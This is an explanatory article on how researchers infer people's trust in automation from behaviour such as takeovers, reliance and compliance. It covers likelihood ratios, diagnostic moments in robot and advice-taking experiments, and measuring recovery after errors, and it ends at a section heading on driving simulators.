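# Inferring trust from behaviour: what single events show, what long observation shows, and how to combine them

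## What trust is and which behaviours are taken as signs of it

Trust in automation is a person's attitude towards a machine that acts on their behalf, such as an autopilot, a driving system or a software agent. Psychologists and engineers study it because people who trust a machine too much tend to miss its failures, while people who trust it too little do without its help. Researchers can't observe an attitude directly, so they either ask people about their trust or infer it from how they use the machine. Such inference depends heavily on timing, because some behaviours are informative only at particular moments and others only over long use.

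Suppose a woman supervises a software agent that handles refund requests for a shop. In the first week, the agent refunds a customer who isn't entitled to the money. She stops the agent, reverses the payment and finishes the case herself. For the rest of the month, she leaves the agent alone. We can't safely infer distrust from her takeover or trust from the weeks without interference. The agent had just made a mistake, and someone who trusted it highly might also have stepped in. In the later weeks, she may have been confident in it or too busy to check.

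The agent's error is an event, meaning a bounded occurrence (such as an error, an alarm or a request for approval) that gives a person a reason or an occasion to act. The weeks that followed are a quiet period, a stretch of use without a visible error, alarm or request. The definition includes "visible" because the agent may have made further mistakes that she never noticed.

### Trust, trustworthiness and trusting behaviour

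*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that another agent will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and much of the research on automation uses this definition. Both uncertainty and vulnerability are necessary. If the supervisor knew in advance how the agent would decide each case, she would not need to trust it, and if a wrong refund cost nobody anything, she could leave the agent running whatever she thought of it.

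Earlier writers defined trust variously as a belief, an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. Lee and See organised these definitions using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but lack the time to switch it on, and would count as distrustful if trust were defined as behaviour.

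The main rival definition comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust within organisations, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the actions of another party. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, class this as an intention and warn that studies with different starting definitions are hard to compare. For example, a supervisor who thinks well of the agent but will not let it handle a very large payment trusts it if trust is an attitude, but not if trust is an intention.

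Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the methods in use, apply the 1995 model to machines. It has six components, and only one of them is trust:

- perceived trustworthiness, which is the person's estimate of the system's qualities;
- propensity, her general tendency to trust;
- trust itself;
- perceived risk;
- risk-taking, which is the behaviour;
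- the outcome.

A person's trust in a system depends on how trustworthy she thinks it is and on her general propensity to trust. She then weighs that trust against the risk she sees, and if trust outweighs risk, she relies on the system and makes herself vulnerable to its mistakes. The result, good or bad, changes how trustworthy she thinks the system is, which affects whether she relies on it next time.

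In the original model, ability, integrity and benevolence make someone trustworthy. Integrity and benevolence don't apply well to machines. Lee and See replace the three qualities with performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (whether its way of working suits the task) and purpose (why its designers built it). For the refund agent, these would be its record of correct decisions, the rules it applies, and whether the shop meant it for such cases.

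In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) separate actual trustworthiness, which depends on the system, from perceived trustworthiness, which depends on the impression a person forms of it. People can misjudge a system's reliability in either direction, so an agent's low failure rate is no evidence that its supervisor trusts it.

Some philosophers argue that nobody can trust a machine, because trust requires a partner with good will or a sense of commitment. On their account, a person can only rely on software, as she relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that even if this is correct, whether people treat AI systems as things to trust is a separate question. They cite a preprint whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". The objection therefore concerns what the attitude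 should be called and doesn't change the problem of measuring it.

### The behaviours that researchers record

Kohn and colleagues list nine behavioural measures. They assign seven to the risk-taking component of the 1995 model, one to outcomes, and none to trust itself. They do not place the ninth, response time, in the model. Mayer and Davis make the same distinction in later work, where they treat the various forms of risk-taking as outcomes of trust.

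| Behaviour | What researchers record | When they can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | How much of the time, or on how many occasions without an alarm, the person leaves the system to act | Continuously |
| Compliance | The share of recommendations or alarms that she follows | At each recommendation or alarm |
| Takeover, or intervention | How often she stops or overrides the system, and for how long | At any time, though often after an event |
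| Verification | How often or how long she checks the system's work | Before a decision, or continuously |
| Delegation | Whether she hands over a task that she could do herself | Whenever she has that choice |
| Decision time | The delay before she accepts or rejects a recommendation | At each recommendation |
| Response time | The delay before she reacts to an alarm or similar event | At each such event |
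| Stake in a trust game | How much money she invests in the system as a partner | In a separate task, usually after use |
| Team performance | How often person and system together reach the right answer | Over a whole block of work |

Reliance means leaving the system to act without interfering. Compliance means doing what the system recommends or responding to its alarm. People comply with a smoke detector when they leave the building because it sounds, and they rely on it when they sleep because it is silent. Lee and See take this distinction from Joachim Meyer, who found that people were more cautious with systems that signal a hazard than with systems that signal normal operation. A score for one is therefore a poor substitute for a score for the other.

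Researchers also need to distinguish compliance from agreement. If a supervisor would have refused a refund anyway, accepting the agent's advice to refuse it is little evidence that she trusts the agent. Some researchers therefore ask people for their own judgement first, then count only the cases where the system's recommendation differed from it.

In a takeover, a person stops or overrides the system and does all or part of the task themselves. It is the opposite of reliance and may last for a single case or for weeks. Kohn and colleagues draw on the work of Lee and Moray, who ran experiments with a simulated plant and proposed that operators lean towards manual control but dislike switching between manual and automatic. On that view, a takeover indicates distrust strong enough to overcome that dislike, and a record of takeovers would not show weaker doubts.

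Verification is the act of checking a particular output or recommendation before or after accepting it. It is one kind of monitoring, which includes any watching of the system or checking of its work, whether or not something has gone wrong. Researchers can use an eye tracker to measure monitoring continuously, recording how often and how long a person looks at the part of the screen where the system works. More checking usually counts as less trust. However, people also weigh the time and effort a check takes, and some experimenters control this deliberately. In one study of a health decision aid, every verification took 30 seconds of the participant's time.

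A person who delegates chooses to hand over a task that she could have kept. Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a strong sign of trust because it requires this choice, whereas reliance can be wholly passive.

Researchers interpret the two measures of delay in opposite ways, so a recorded time can be interpreted only once it is clear which delay was measured. They take a quick decision to accept a recommendation as a sign of trust, because the person saw no need to think it over. They also take a slow response to an alarm as a sign of trust, because someone who depends on the machine is unprepared to act when action is needed. The evidence for the second interpretation is mixed, and Kohn and colleagues repeat other researchers' advice to use it with caution.

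The last two rows of the table are further removed from everyday use. In the trust game, a participant sends money to a partner in the hope of a larger return, and researchers have used automated systems as the partner. Team performance can be used to measure trust only in an experiment where the system never errs, so that following it always gives the right answer. Even then, a skilled person could reach the right answer without its help.

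### Counting acts and timing states

Researchers who study animals have long had to decide whether to count a behaviour or time it. *Observational Study of Behavior* (Altmann, 1974), a guide to sampling methods for observing social groups, divides behaviours into events, which are instantaneous, and states, which have duration. The same behaviour can be recorded as either. "The monkey sat down" records an event, and "the monkey is sitting" records a state. Altmann's events are things the animal does, whereas research on automation more often uses the word for things that happen to the person, such as an alarm. A takeover is therefore an event in Altmann's sense, but in automation research it is usually a response to an event.

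The kind of record needed depends on the research question. Questions about how often something happens require counts, and questions about how long it lasts or what share of the time it fills require durations. Altmann shows that even a seemingly clear question, such as whether males are more aggressive than females, needs different data depending on what it means. It could mean that males spend more of the day in aggressive behaviour, start more fights, or more often respond to aggression with aggression.

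The question "Does she trust the agent?" is ambiguous in the same way. One supervisor might take over ten times in a month, for a minute each time, while her colleague takes over once and keeps manual control for two weeks. The supervisor looks more distrustful if we count takeovers, but her colleague does if we measure time in manual control. Someone who logs the start and end of every takeover can calculate both measures, whereas durations can't be recovered from a count alone.

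Counting events can also mislead when an event begins before the observation session. Under Altmann's rule, an observer scores an event only if its defining moment, usually its onset, falls within the session. If a supervisor switched the agent off the evening before the study began and never let it work while she was being watched, the observer would score no takeovers.

Raw counts also need a denominator. Altmann distinguishes rates per unit of time, such as takeovers per hour, from conditional probabilities, which depend on something else having happened first, such as takeovers per error. Here each error is an opportunity, meaning an occasion when the person could have shown the behaviour. If the refund agent made one visible mistake in the month and its supervisor took over once, she looks vigilant when measured by opportunities (one out of one) but relaxed when measured by time (once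 in about 160 working hours).

The timing of observation can distort either figure. Altmann describes records of baboons that show a peak of social behaviour around midday. This peak may have arisen because the observers were more likely to take their break when nothing interesting was happening, so the middays they recorded were probably the lively ones. A company that saves screen recordings only around alarms would get a similarly biased picture of how its staff supervise an agent.

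### Momentary, learned and dispositional trust

Different parts of a person's trust in a system also change at different speeds. Hoff and Bashir (2015) divided trust into situational, learned and dispositional trust, and Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, explain how these relate.

Momentary trust is a person's trust in a system at a given moment. It corresponds to Hoff and Bashir's situational trust and depends on the task, the surroundings and the person's self-confidence. A driver may trust her car to keep its lane on a dry motorway and stop trusting it when heavy rain begins.

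Learned trust is the trust a person has built up from experience with that system, and it changes more slowly. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, used it on the same route ten times over two months. Their trust, measured by questionnaire, rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth.

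Dispositional trust is the general readiness to trust such systems that a person has before encountering any particular one. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) wrote one with six items, which people answer before and after an experiment so that researchers can compare their initial trust with their trust after using the system. According to Lee and See, a person's predisposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous and matters less as they gain experience.

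Disposition is also hard to read from behaviour. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the failures of a system with constant reliability, while the others detected 18.7%. One would expect the high scorers to detect fewer. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that highly trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

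Walker and colleagues complain that Hoff and Bashir's model does not clearly separate situational trust from learned trust, and that researchers use the two terms interchangeably. The two depend on each other, since learned trust grows out of a series of particular situations. But they require different observations, so anyone inferring trust from behaviour first has to decide which of the three levels to study.

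For example, if the shop wants to know how far the supervisor trusted the refund agent just after its mistake, her takeover is relevant and the following three weeks are nearly useless. If it wants to know how much she has come to trust the agent over the month, the takeover is one occasion among many. If it is about to buy a different agent and wants to know how readily she will trust that one, neither the takeover nor the three weeks helps much, because both involve a single agent and reflect its record as well as her general readiness to trust.

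Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which trust attaches to separate functions of a system rather than to the whole. After the wrong refund, for example, the supervisor may doubt the agent's handling of refunds and still trust it completely to sort the incoming mail. They use temporal specificity for the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in a system's capability. If a person's trust has low temporal specificity, a single error will change it little, and a researcher who looks for a change in behaviour directly afterwards may find none.

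### Other causes of the same behaviour

Even when a researcher is considering the right level of trust, the behaviour may have another cause. Kohn and colleagues call this an example of the inverse problem, in which a researcher sees effects and has to infer their causes. Stites and colleagues point out that two people can both decide to rely on a system even though only one of them thinks it is trustworthy.

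Workload is the most familiar alternative explanation. Busy people may leave a system alone because they have no attention to spare, which looks like high trust in the data. But people with too little to do may start checking the system routinely, which looks like distrust.

High perceived risk has the opposite effect, making people rely more on themselves. A supervisor might let the agent refund ten pounds but take over at a thousand, even if her opinion of it has not changed. When little can go wrong, people will rely on a system they do not especially trust, so their reliance can be mistaken for trust.

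Whether a person relies on a machine depends as much on her confidence in her own skill as on her confidence in the machine. Lee and Moray's work suggests that operators rely on automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in manual control. A new employee may therefore leave a mediocre agent running because she expects to do worse herself, and an expert may take over from a good one. Lee and See note that operators also sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. A takeover or delegation made out of such curiosity has little to do with trust.

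Habit is harder to detect. If operators dislike switching between manual and automatic control, they tend to stay in whichever mode they are in. Twenty days of uninterrupted reliance may then reflect one decision on the first day rather than twenty judgements that the agent could be left to run on its own.

Empirical studies also find these gaps between attitude and behaviour. Everett and colleagues review studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers control for other known causes of the behaviour and check that their behavioural measure correlates with another measure of trust. They add that few studies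 do so.

A system's design can produce trusting behaviour with hardly any contribution from the person. In Lee and See's account, time constraints and configuration errors come between the intention to rely on a system and the act, so someone may rely on it, or not, against her own intention. Default settings have a similar effect. If the refund agent runs until somebody stops it, the supervisor's three quiet weeks required no action from her and would look the same if she had forgotten the agent existed. If the shop had required her approval before every payment, she would have left a record of several hundred decisions, even with the same attitude.

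## Finding the moments at which behaviour distinguishes trust from distrust

Behaviour is informative about trust, or diagnostic, only to the extent that trusting and distrusting people would act differently in the same situation. If the supervisor would approve every routine-looking refund whether or not she trusted the agent, several hundred approvals don't help us work out her attitude, even though they look like much more evidence than a single takeover.

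### The likelihood ratio

To quantify this for each kind of situation, a researcher needs the probability *p* that a distrusting person takes over and the probability *q* that a trusting person does. Trust comes in degrees, but sorting people into two groups keeps the arithmetic simple.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of what the person did if she distrusts the system, divided by the probability of the same act if she trusts it. If *p* is the probability that she takes over when she distrusts the system, and *q* the probability that she does so when she trusts it, the ratio is *p*/*q* for a takeover and (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) for leaving the system alone. A ratio above 1 is evidence of distrust, a ratio below 1 is evidence of trust, and a ratio of exactly 1 is evidence of neither. The researcher multiplies the prior odds of distrust by the ratio to get the new odds.

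Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a visible error a distrusting user takes over with probability 0.8 and a trusting user with probability 0.3. On a task where nothing has visibly gone wrong, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01.

| Situation | Takeover if distrusting (*p*) | Takeover if trusting (*q*) | Ratio for a takeover | Ratio for no takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible error | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 0.29 |
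| Quiet task | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 0.98 |

If the researcher starts with a 50% probability that the user is distrusting, it rises to 73% when the user takes over after an error and falls to 22% when the user leaves the system alone after an error. On a quiet task, the user will almost certainly do nothing, which lowers the probability only from 50% to 49.5%.

A takeover on a quiet task, when nothing has gone wrong, has a slightly higher ratio than a takeover after an error, so it is at least as strong a sign of distrust. But even a distrusting user takes over on only three quiet tasks in a hundred, so the researcher may wait a long time to see it happen.

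### Why one error can be worth 41 quiet tasks

A researcher who is deciding what to observe doesn't yet know what the user will do, so she needs an average over the possible outcomes. Statisticians average the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, because logarithms add up where ratios multiply. If the user is in fact distrusting, the average for one observation is:

*I* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

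This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the expected information from one observation. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, and one nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The divergence is zero when the two groups behave identically and grows as their behaviour becomes more different.

In the invented example, an error yields 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.7), or about 0.534 nats of expected evidence. A quiet task yields 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99), or about 0.013 nats, so one error provides about as much expected evidence as 41 quiet tasks.

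The quiet tasks are still worth keeping, because each supplies almost no evidence but together they can add up. Suppose the user handles 200 tasks in a month and 8 of them contain a visible error. The errors supply 8 × 0.534, or about 4.3 nats, and the 192 quiet tasks together supply about 2.5 nats, which is 37% of the total.

The share of evidence that comes from quiet tasks depends on how often the system visibly fails. It is 18% at a visible-error rate of 10%, half at about 2.4%, and 71% at 1%. The total evidence also shrinks as errors become rarer, from 6.8 nats to about 3.7 in a month with only two errors. A researcher studying a more reliable system therefore learns less from events alone and has to watch for longer.

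These figures assume that the user is distrusting. If she is trusting, the same calculation with the two groups swapped gives 0.583 nats for an error and 0.009 for a quiet task, so an error provides as much evidence as about 63 quiet tasks, and the quiet tasks supply about 28% of the month's evidence. It takes more quiet tasks to confirm trust than to expose distrust, because a trusting user mostly does what a distrusting user would also do.

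The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent given the user's attitude, so that what she does on one task doesn't affect what she does on the next. The 6.8 nats would turn even odds into roughly 900 to 1, which is more certainty than anyone should claim from watching one person for a month. If she leaves the agent alone out of habit, her 192 quiet tasks are much closer to one observation than to 192. Such correlations affect how many occasions are worth collecting.

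Small errors in the low probabilities can also change the result substantially. If distrusting users take over on 2% of quiet tasks instead of 3%, the share of evidence from quiet tasks drops from 37% to 15%. Few researchers could tell those two rates apart without very long records, so the figure of 41 is only an illustration of the method. A researcher with real data would need to estimate all four probabilities, for instance by comparing the takeovers of people whose trust she has measured another way.

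### Stakes and the diagnostic moment

In an experiment with a robot arm, only some moments within a single task distinguished trust from distrust. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2019), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked people to clear a table with the robot. The table held three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Each time the robot reached for an object, the participant could let it continue or step in and move the object herself.

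The researchers told participants the scoring in advance. A successful move by the robot earned 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The penalty was 0 points for a dropped bottle, 4 for a dropped can and 9 for a broken glass. If the participant stepped in, the score was always zero.

With these payoffs, letting the robot try a bottle can never score less than stepping in, so even someone who expects it to fail has no reason to stop it. For the glass, if *b* is the participant's estimate of the robot's chance of success, the expected score from leaving it alone is 3*b* − 9(1 − *b*), which is positive only when *b* is above 75%. The threshold for the can is about 67%. If a participant simply maximised her expected score, her choices at the bottles would not show how much she trusted the robot, but her choice at the glass would show whether her confidence in it was above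 or below 75%.

People behaved roughly in this way. Chen and colleagues ran the task online with 201 participants and in the laboratory with 20, and asked about trust at each step. Participants let the robot move the bottles even when they reported low trust, but they stopped it when it came to the glass unless they trusted it more.

They also intervened more at the glass at most levels of trust, because more was at stake. So a researcher can't compare raw takeover rates between objects and call the difference distrust. The glass is diagnostic because the takeover rate falls more steeply there than at other objects as trust rises.

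The effect of trust on behaviour was nonetheless modest. Chen and colleagues compared a statistical model of takeovers that included trust with one that ignored it, using data from 222 earlier participants. The model with trust had a log-likelihood only about 3 higher (−153.37 against −156.40), and it also had more parameters to adjust. The researchers attributed the weak fit of both models to large differences between people.

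Testing people at the most diagnostic moment also has a drawback, because their trust at that moment depends partly on the order in which the robot moves the objects. One version of the robot went for the glass first, and participants intervened often. Another moved the bottles first, and participants stopped it at the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory, because its earlier successes had given them time to gain trust. A takeover at the glass is therefore evidence about trust at that point in the task.

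### Disagreement trials in advice-taking

When a system gives advice instead of acting, the diagnostic moments are the cases where its advice differs from the person's own first answer.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, recorded people's answers before and after they received advice from an automated aid. Their 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial, they saw a pair of pictures and had to identify the one they had seen before. They chose a picture, rated their confidence, saw the aid's recommendation, and chose again.

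When the aid agreed with a participant's first choice, hardly anyone changed it. Only one participant ever abandoned a wrong answer that the aid had agreed with, and only five ever abandoned a correct one. When the aid disagreed, keeping and changing the answer were both common. Between 63 and 72 participants showed each of the four possible patterns (keeping or changing a right or wrong answer). Agreement trials have a likelihood ratio close to 1 because people nearly always keep their answer, whether or not they trust the aid, so a researcher can expect to learn about reliance only from disagreement trials.

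*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) builds this restriction into its definition. The framework has a human recommender, an AI recommender and a decision-maker who chooses between their recommendations. Reliance is the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that the two recommendations differ:

γ = Pr[*a* = *y*ᴬᴵ | *y*ᴬᴵ ≠ *y*ᴴ]

Here *a* is the final choice, *y*ᴬᴵ the AI's recommendation and *y*ᴴ the human's. Where the recommendations match, the framework leaves reliance undefined.

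*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) defines reliance more broadly, as the proportion of AI recommendations that people follow, whether or not they initially disagreed.

The two definitions can rank people in opposite orders. Suppose two employees each receive 100 recommendations and always keep their own answer when it matches the system's. The first would have given the same answer as the system in 90 cases, and she adopts its advice in 2 of the other 10. The second would have given the same answer in 60 cases, and she adopts its advice in 28 of the other 40. Overall, the first employee follows 92% of the recommendations and the second 88%. Counting only disagreements, the first relies on the system 20% of the time and the second 70%. The first employee's overall figure is higher because her own answers match the system's more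 often.

Some measures further separate disagreements by who was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a framework by Schemmer and colleagues with two components. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the advice, out of those where their first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right and the advice was wrong. These components are useful for judging whether reliance was appropriate. But switching to bad advice is as much evidence of trust as switching to good advice, provided the person couldn't tell which it was.

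Disagreement trials are rarely a fair sample of the work, because people and systems tend to disagree on harder cases, where people are less sure of themselves. A person may then switch to the system's answer because she was guessing, rather than because she trusts the system. Yang and colleagues' confidence rating partly addresses this, since an analyst can compare switches by people who were equally sure of their first answer. Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because in ordinary use people often see the advice before they have formed a view, and people who have had to state an answer may defend it.

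### Strain tests in close relationships

When both partners in a couple want the same thing, a selfish partner and a caring one will behave alike. In 1989 the psychologists John Holmes and John Rempel argued that trust in a close relationship develops through "diagnostic situations", also called strain tests, in which one partner's interests conflict with the other's or with those of the relationship.

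*Commitment, Pro-Relationship Behavior, and Trust in Close Relationships* (Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of Mary, who is rude to John. His immediate impulse is to be rude in return. If he stays conciliatory instead, Mary has some evidence that he cares about her and the relationship, because he has acted against that impulse. His politeness on a pleasant evening would have been much weaker evidence, because it would have required no such restraint.

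A strain test is therefore mainly evidence of trustworthiness. Mary learns about John's motives, and her trust in him may rise or fall as a result. A takeover, by contrast, is evidence of the attitude of the person who takes over.

The two kinds of evidence are harder to separate when both parties are people. In Simpson's model (*Psychological foundations of trust*, 2007), each partner's existing level of trust affects how both of them enter a strain test and behave in it. *Trust and Responsiveness in Strain-Test Situations* (Shallcross and Simpson, 2012) tested this with 92 couples who were married or had lived together for at least three years.

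Each partner completed a 17-item questionnaire about trust in the other. A week later, the couple came to a laboratory, where each named something they really wanted to do that would require the greatest sacrifice from the other. Requests ranged from small ones, such as a weekly dance class plus an evening for meditation, to large ones, such as a long period of work in a distant country without the partner. The couple discussed each request on video for six or seven minutes, so each partner was the asker once and the responder once. Five trained observers rated how far the responder accommodated the request, for example by helping to plan for it, and another five rated how collaboratively the asker reacted.

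Responders who trusted their partners more were more accommodating, with a correlation of 0.41. When the request required a larger sacrifice, highly trusting responders accommodated more and less trusting ones accommodated less, so the two groups were easier to tell apart. Similarly, the wine glass in the robot experiment showed differences in trust because more depended on the choice.

The responder's behaviour in this study was related to the responder's own trust, even though the theory treats it as a sign of the responder's motives. An observer who saw one partner refuse could not tell how much of the refusal came from low trust and how much from unwillingness. The correlation of 0.41 between trust and accommodation leaves more than four fifths of the variation in accommodation unexplained. The askers also chose their own requests, and those who trusted their partners more asked for larger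 sacrifices, so the severity of the test depended partly on the asker's trust.

Other traits can produce the same refusal. In *Buffering the responses of avoidantly attached romantic partners in strain test situations*, Farrell, Simpson and colleagues found that responders with a more avoidant attachment style, who tend to keep an emotional distance, were less accommodating when their partners asked for a major sacrifice. The partners also don't judge these moments neutrally. In Shallcross and Simpson's study, highly trusting askers thought they had received more accommodation than the observers' ratings supported.

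Rempel's later work also casts doubt on the assumption that behaviour changes steadily with trust. *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships* describes a study of 35 couples who discussed a difficult issue. Those with medium trust made the most negative remarks about each other's motives. Those with the least trust spoke fairly benignly, although their private ratings were the most negative. Rempel's view is that people with medium trust still have enough hope to risk a confrontation, while people with low trust protect themselves by withdrawing.

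If something similar happens with machines, a supervisor who keeps correcting an agent may trust it more than a colleague who has quietly stopped giving it important work. A likelihood ratio for two groups would not show this. The researcher would have to estimate the probability of each behaviour at low, medium and high trust, and count withdrawal as a behaviour too.

Hiatt and Lambert argue in *Trust Tests* that people sometimes set up informal experiments to find out whether someone can be trusted, instead of waiting for a strain test to arise. An employer could plant a wrong refund to see whether the supervisor steps in. This would produce a diagnostic event without a long wait, but the planted error may lower the trust the employer wants to measure.

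### Conditions for reading a takeover

Even when an error is visible, a person's response to it distinguishes trust from distrust only if she notices the error, can act on it, knows what is at stake, and is not guided mainly by confidence in her own skill.

Whether the person noticed the error matters most when they do nothing. In the invented example, if users notice only half of the visible errors and otherwise behave as they would on a quiet task, the probability of a takeover after an error is 0.415 for a distrusting user and 0.155 for a trusting one. The expected information drops from 0.534 nats to 0.194. A takeover is almost as informative as before, favouring distrust by 2.68 to 1, but leaving the system alone now favours trust by only 1.4 to 1, down from 3.5 to 1. A researcher who can't establish that the user saw the error should therefore be much more cautious about inferring trust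 from inaction than about inferring distrust from a takeover.

The person must also have had a real chance to step in. If the payment has left the account by the time the supervisor reads about it, or if only her manager can stop the agent, trusting and distrusting supervisors will both appear to rely on the agent. Chen and colleagues met this condition by offering a choice before every movement, and in the laboratory participants had a button that stopped the robot. Outside an experiment, researchers need both a log of takeovers and a record of when a takeover was possible, including whether the person was at her desk.

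Participants in the robot experiment also knew the consequences of each possible failure. If participants don't know these, a researcher may mistake a different view of the risk for a different level of trust. A supervisor who believes the bank can reverse any refund may ignore an error that alarms her colleague, even if both rate the agent's competence equally. Participants must also have something to lose. Kohn and colleagues mention performance bonuses and simulated attacks on a convoy among the ways experimenters create such a risk.

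The condition on self-confidence is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose an expert can finish a case faster herself, so she would take over after 90% of errors if she distrusted the agent and after 85% if she trusted it. Her takeovers will be frequent and conspicuous, but each error yields only about 0.011 nats of evidence about her trust, less than a single quiet task in the original example.

A researcher can measure people's skill or confidence beforehand and compare those with similar scores. But this correction may also remove some of the trust the researcher wants to measure. Yang and colleagues found that correct advice raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong, and they conclude that self-confidence and trust are probably not independent. Someone who discovers that she is bad at a task may come to trust the system more as a result, and an analysis that holds her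 confidence constant would not count part of that change as trust.

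## Measuring how someone responds to an error

To find out how an error affects someone's trust, researchers have to compare that person's behaviour before and after the error. If the refund agent's supervisor checks half of its payments in the week after a wrong refund, she may have lost confidence in the agent, or she may have been checking half of them all along.

### Baseline, reaction and recovery

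Researchers first record a baseline of how the person behaves, or rates her trust, on several ordinary occasions before the error. They also decide in advance which window after the error to examine, such as the next ten refunds, because if they chose it after seeing the data, they could nearly always find one in which trust seems to have fallen. Counting the window in opportunities usually works better than counting it in hours, because a supervisor who handles two refunds on a slow afternoon has little chance to show a reaction. The researchers score the immediate reaction within the window, then keep recording in the same way to follow the recovery.

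From this record they can calculate three quantities: the drop, the drop relative to the baseline, and the speed of recovery. The invented figures below show the share of refunds that three supervisors let the agent handle without checking.

| Supervisor | Before the error | Next 10 refunds | 50 refunds later | Drop | Drop relative to baseline | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
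| Anna | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 points | 33% | 50% |
| Beth | 50% | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 60% | 100% |
| Carla | 90% | 80% | 80% | 10 points | 11% | 0% |

Anna's and Beth's reliance drops by the same amount, but that amount is a third of Anna's earlier reliance and more than half of Beth's. Beth is the only one who returns to her old level, yet she still relies on the agent least of the three. Carla hardly reacts, but she never fully recovers. If the shop looked only at the last stretch of refunds, it would wrongly conclude that the error had affected Beth most and Carla least.

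The share recovered is the later level minus the lowest level, divided by the drop. When the drop is small, a change of one or two refunds can move this share from 0% to 100%.

The immediate reaction is harder to interpret than it appears in the table, because it depends both on how much the supervisor trusted the agent before the error and on what she has just learned from it. If she stops the agent within seconds, she was probably watching it closely, which is evidence about her earlier trust. If she is still checking more payments a week later, she has probably changed her mind about the agent. Her takeover reflects some of both, because she has already seen the mistake when she acts. Researchers can partly separate the two by treating the time she took to notice the error as evidence about her earlier trust, and her behaviour on later refunds without errors as evidence of the change.

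### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

In 1992, Lee and Moray published an experiment that tracked trust through two faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant. As Yang and colleagues describe it, participants ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, rating their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump was reliable and fell sharply after each fault.

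Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial as a function of trust on the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. A simplified version is:

*T*ₜ = *a* + φ*T*ₜ₋₁ + *b* × outputₜ − *c* × faultₜ

Here φ, a number between 0 and 1, is the persistence of trust from one trial to the next, and *c* is the immediate effect of a fault. If nothing else goes wrong, the part of the drop that remains after *n* trials is φⁿ*c*. Suppose a fault lowers trust by 3 points. Five trials later, about 1 point of the drop remains if φ is 0.8, and about 2.3 points remain if φ is 0.95. Two people can therefore have the same initial drop but recover at very different speeds.

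Operators weigh their trust in the automation against their confidence in manual control (Lee and Moray, 1994), so the same loss of trust can lead to different behaviour. If a fault lowers an operator's trust from 7 to 5, she stays in automatic mode when her self-confidence is 4 and switches to manual when it is 6. A researcher who saw only the control settings would record no reaction in the first case and a complete one in the second.

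### How much a single error changes trust

Lee and Moray's participants met only two faults in 50 trials. Participants in Yang and colleagues' picture-recognition experiment received 12, 8 or 4 wrong recommendations in 40 trials, depending on whether the automated aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each trial, and the researchers calculated the change from one rating to the next.

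On average, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points and a correct one raised it by 1.2 to 1.9, depending on the participant's own answers. When the participant's first and final answers were both right, trust fell by an average of 3.7 points after a wrong recommendation and rose by 1.2 after a correct one. At those rates, about three correct recommendations make up for a wrong one.

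Trust also fell less after errors that did no harm. When a participant's first answer was right and the aid's was wrong, her trust fell by 5.0 points if she switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if she kept her own. Yang and colleagues attribute this to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Participants may also have switched when they trusted the aid more and so had more trust to lose. In that case, a participant's answer would both indicate her trust before the error and affect how much trust she lost.

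The aid's overall reliability made no significant difference to the size of these changes. But by the last trial, average trust was 56.6 points in the group with the 70% aid and 81.6 in the group with the 90% aid. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the accumulated effect of the 70% aid's additional errors. With only a single rating at the end, they would have seen the gap but not how it arose.

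### Malfunctions and takeover requests in driving simulators

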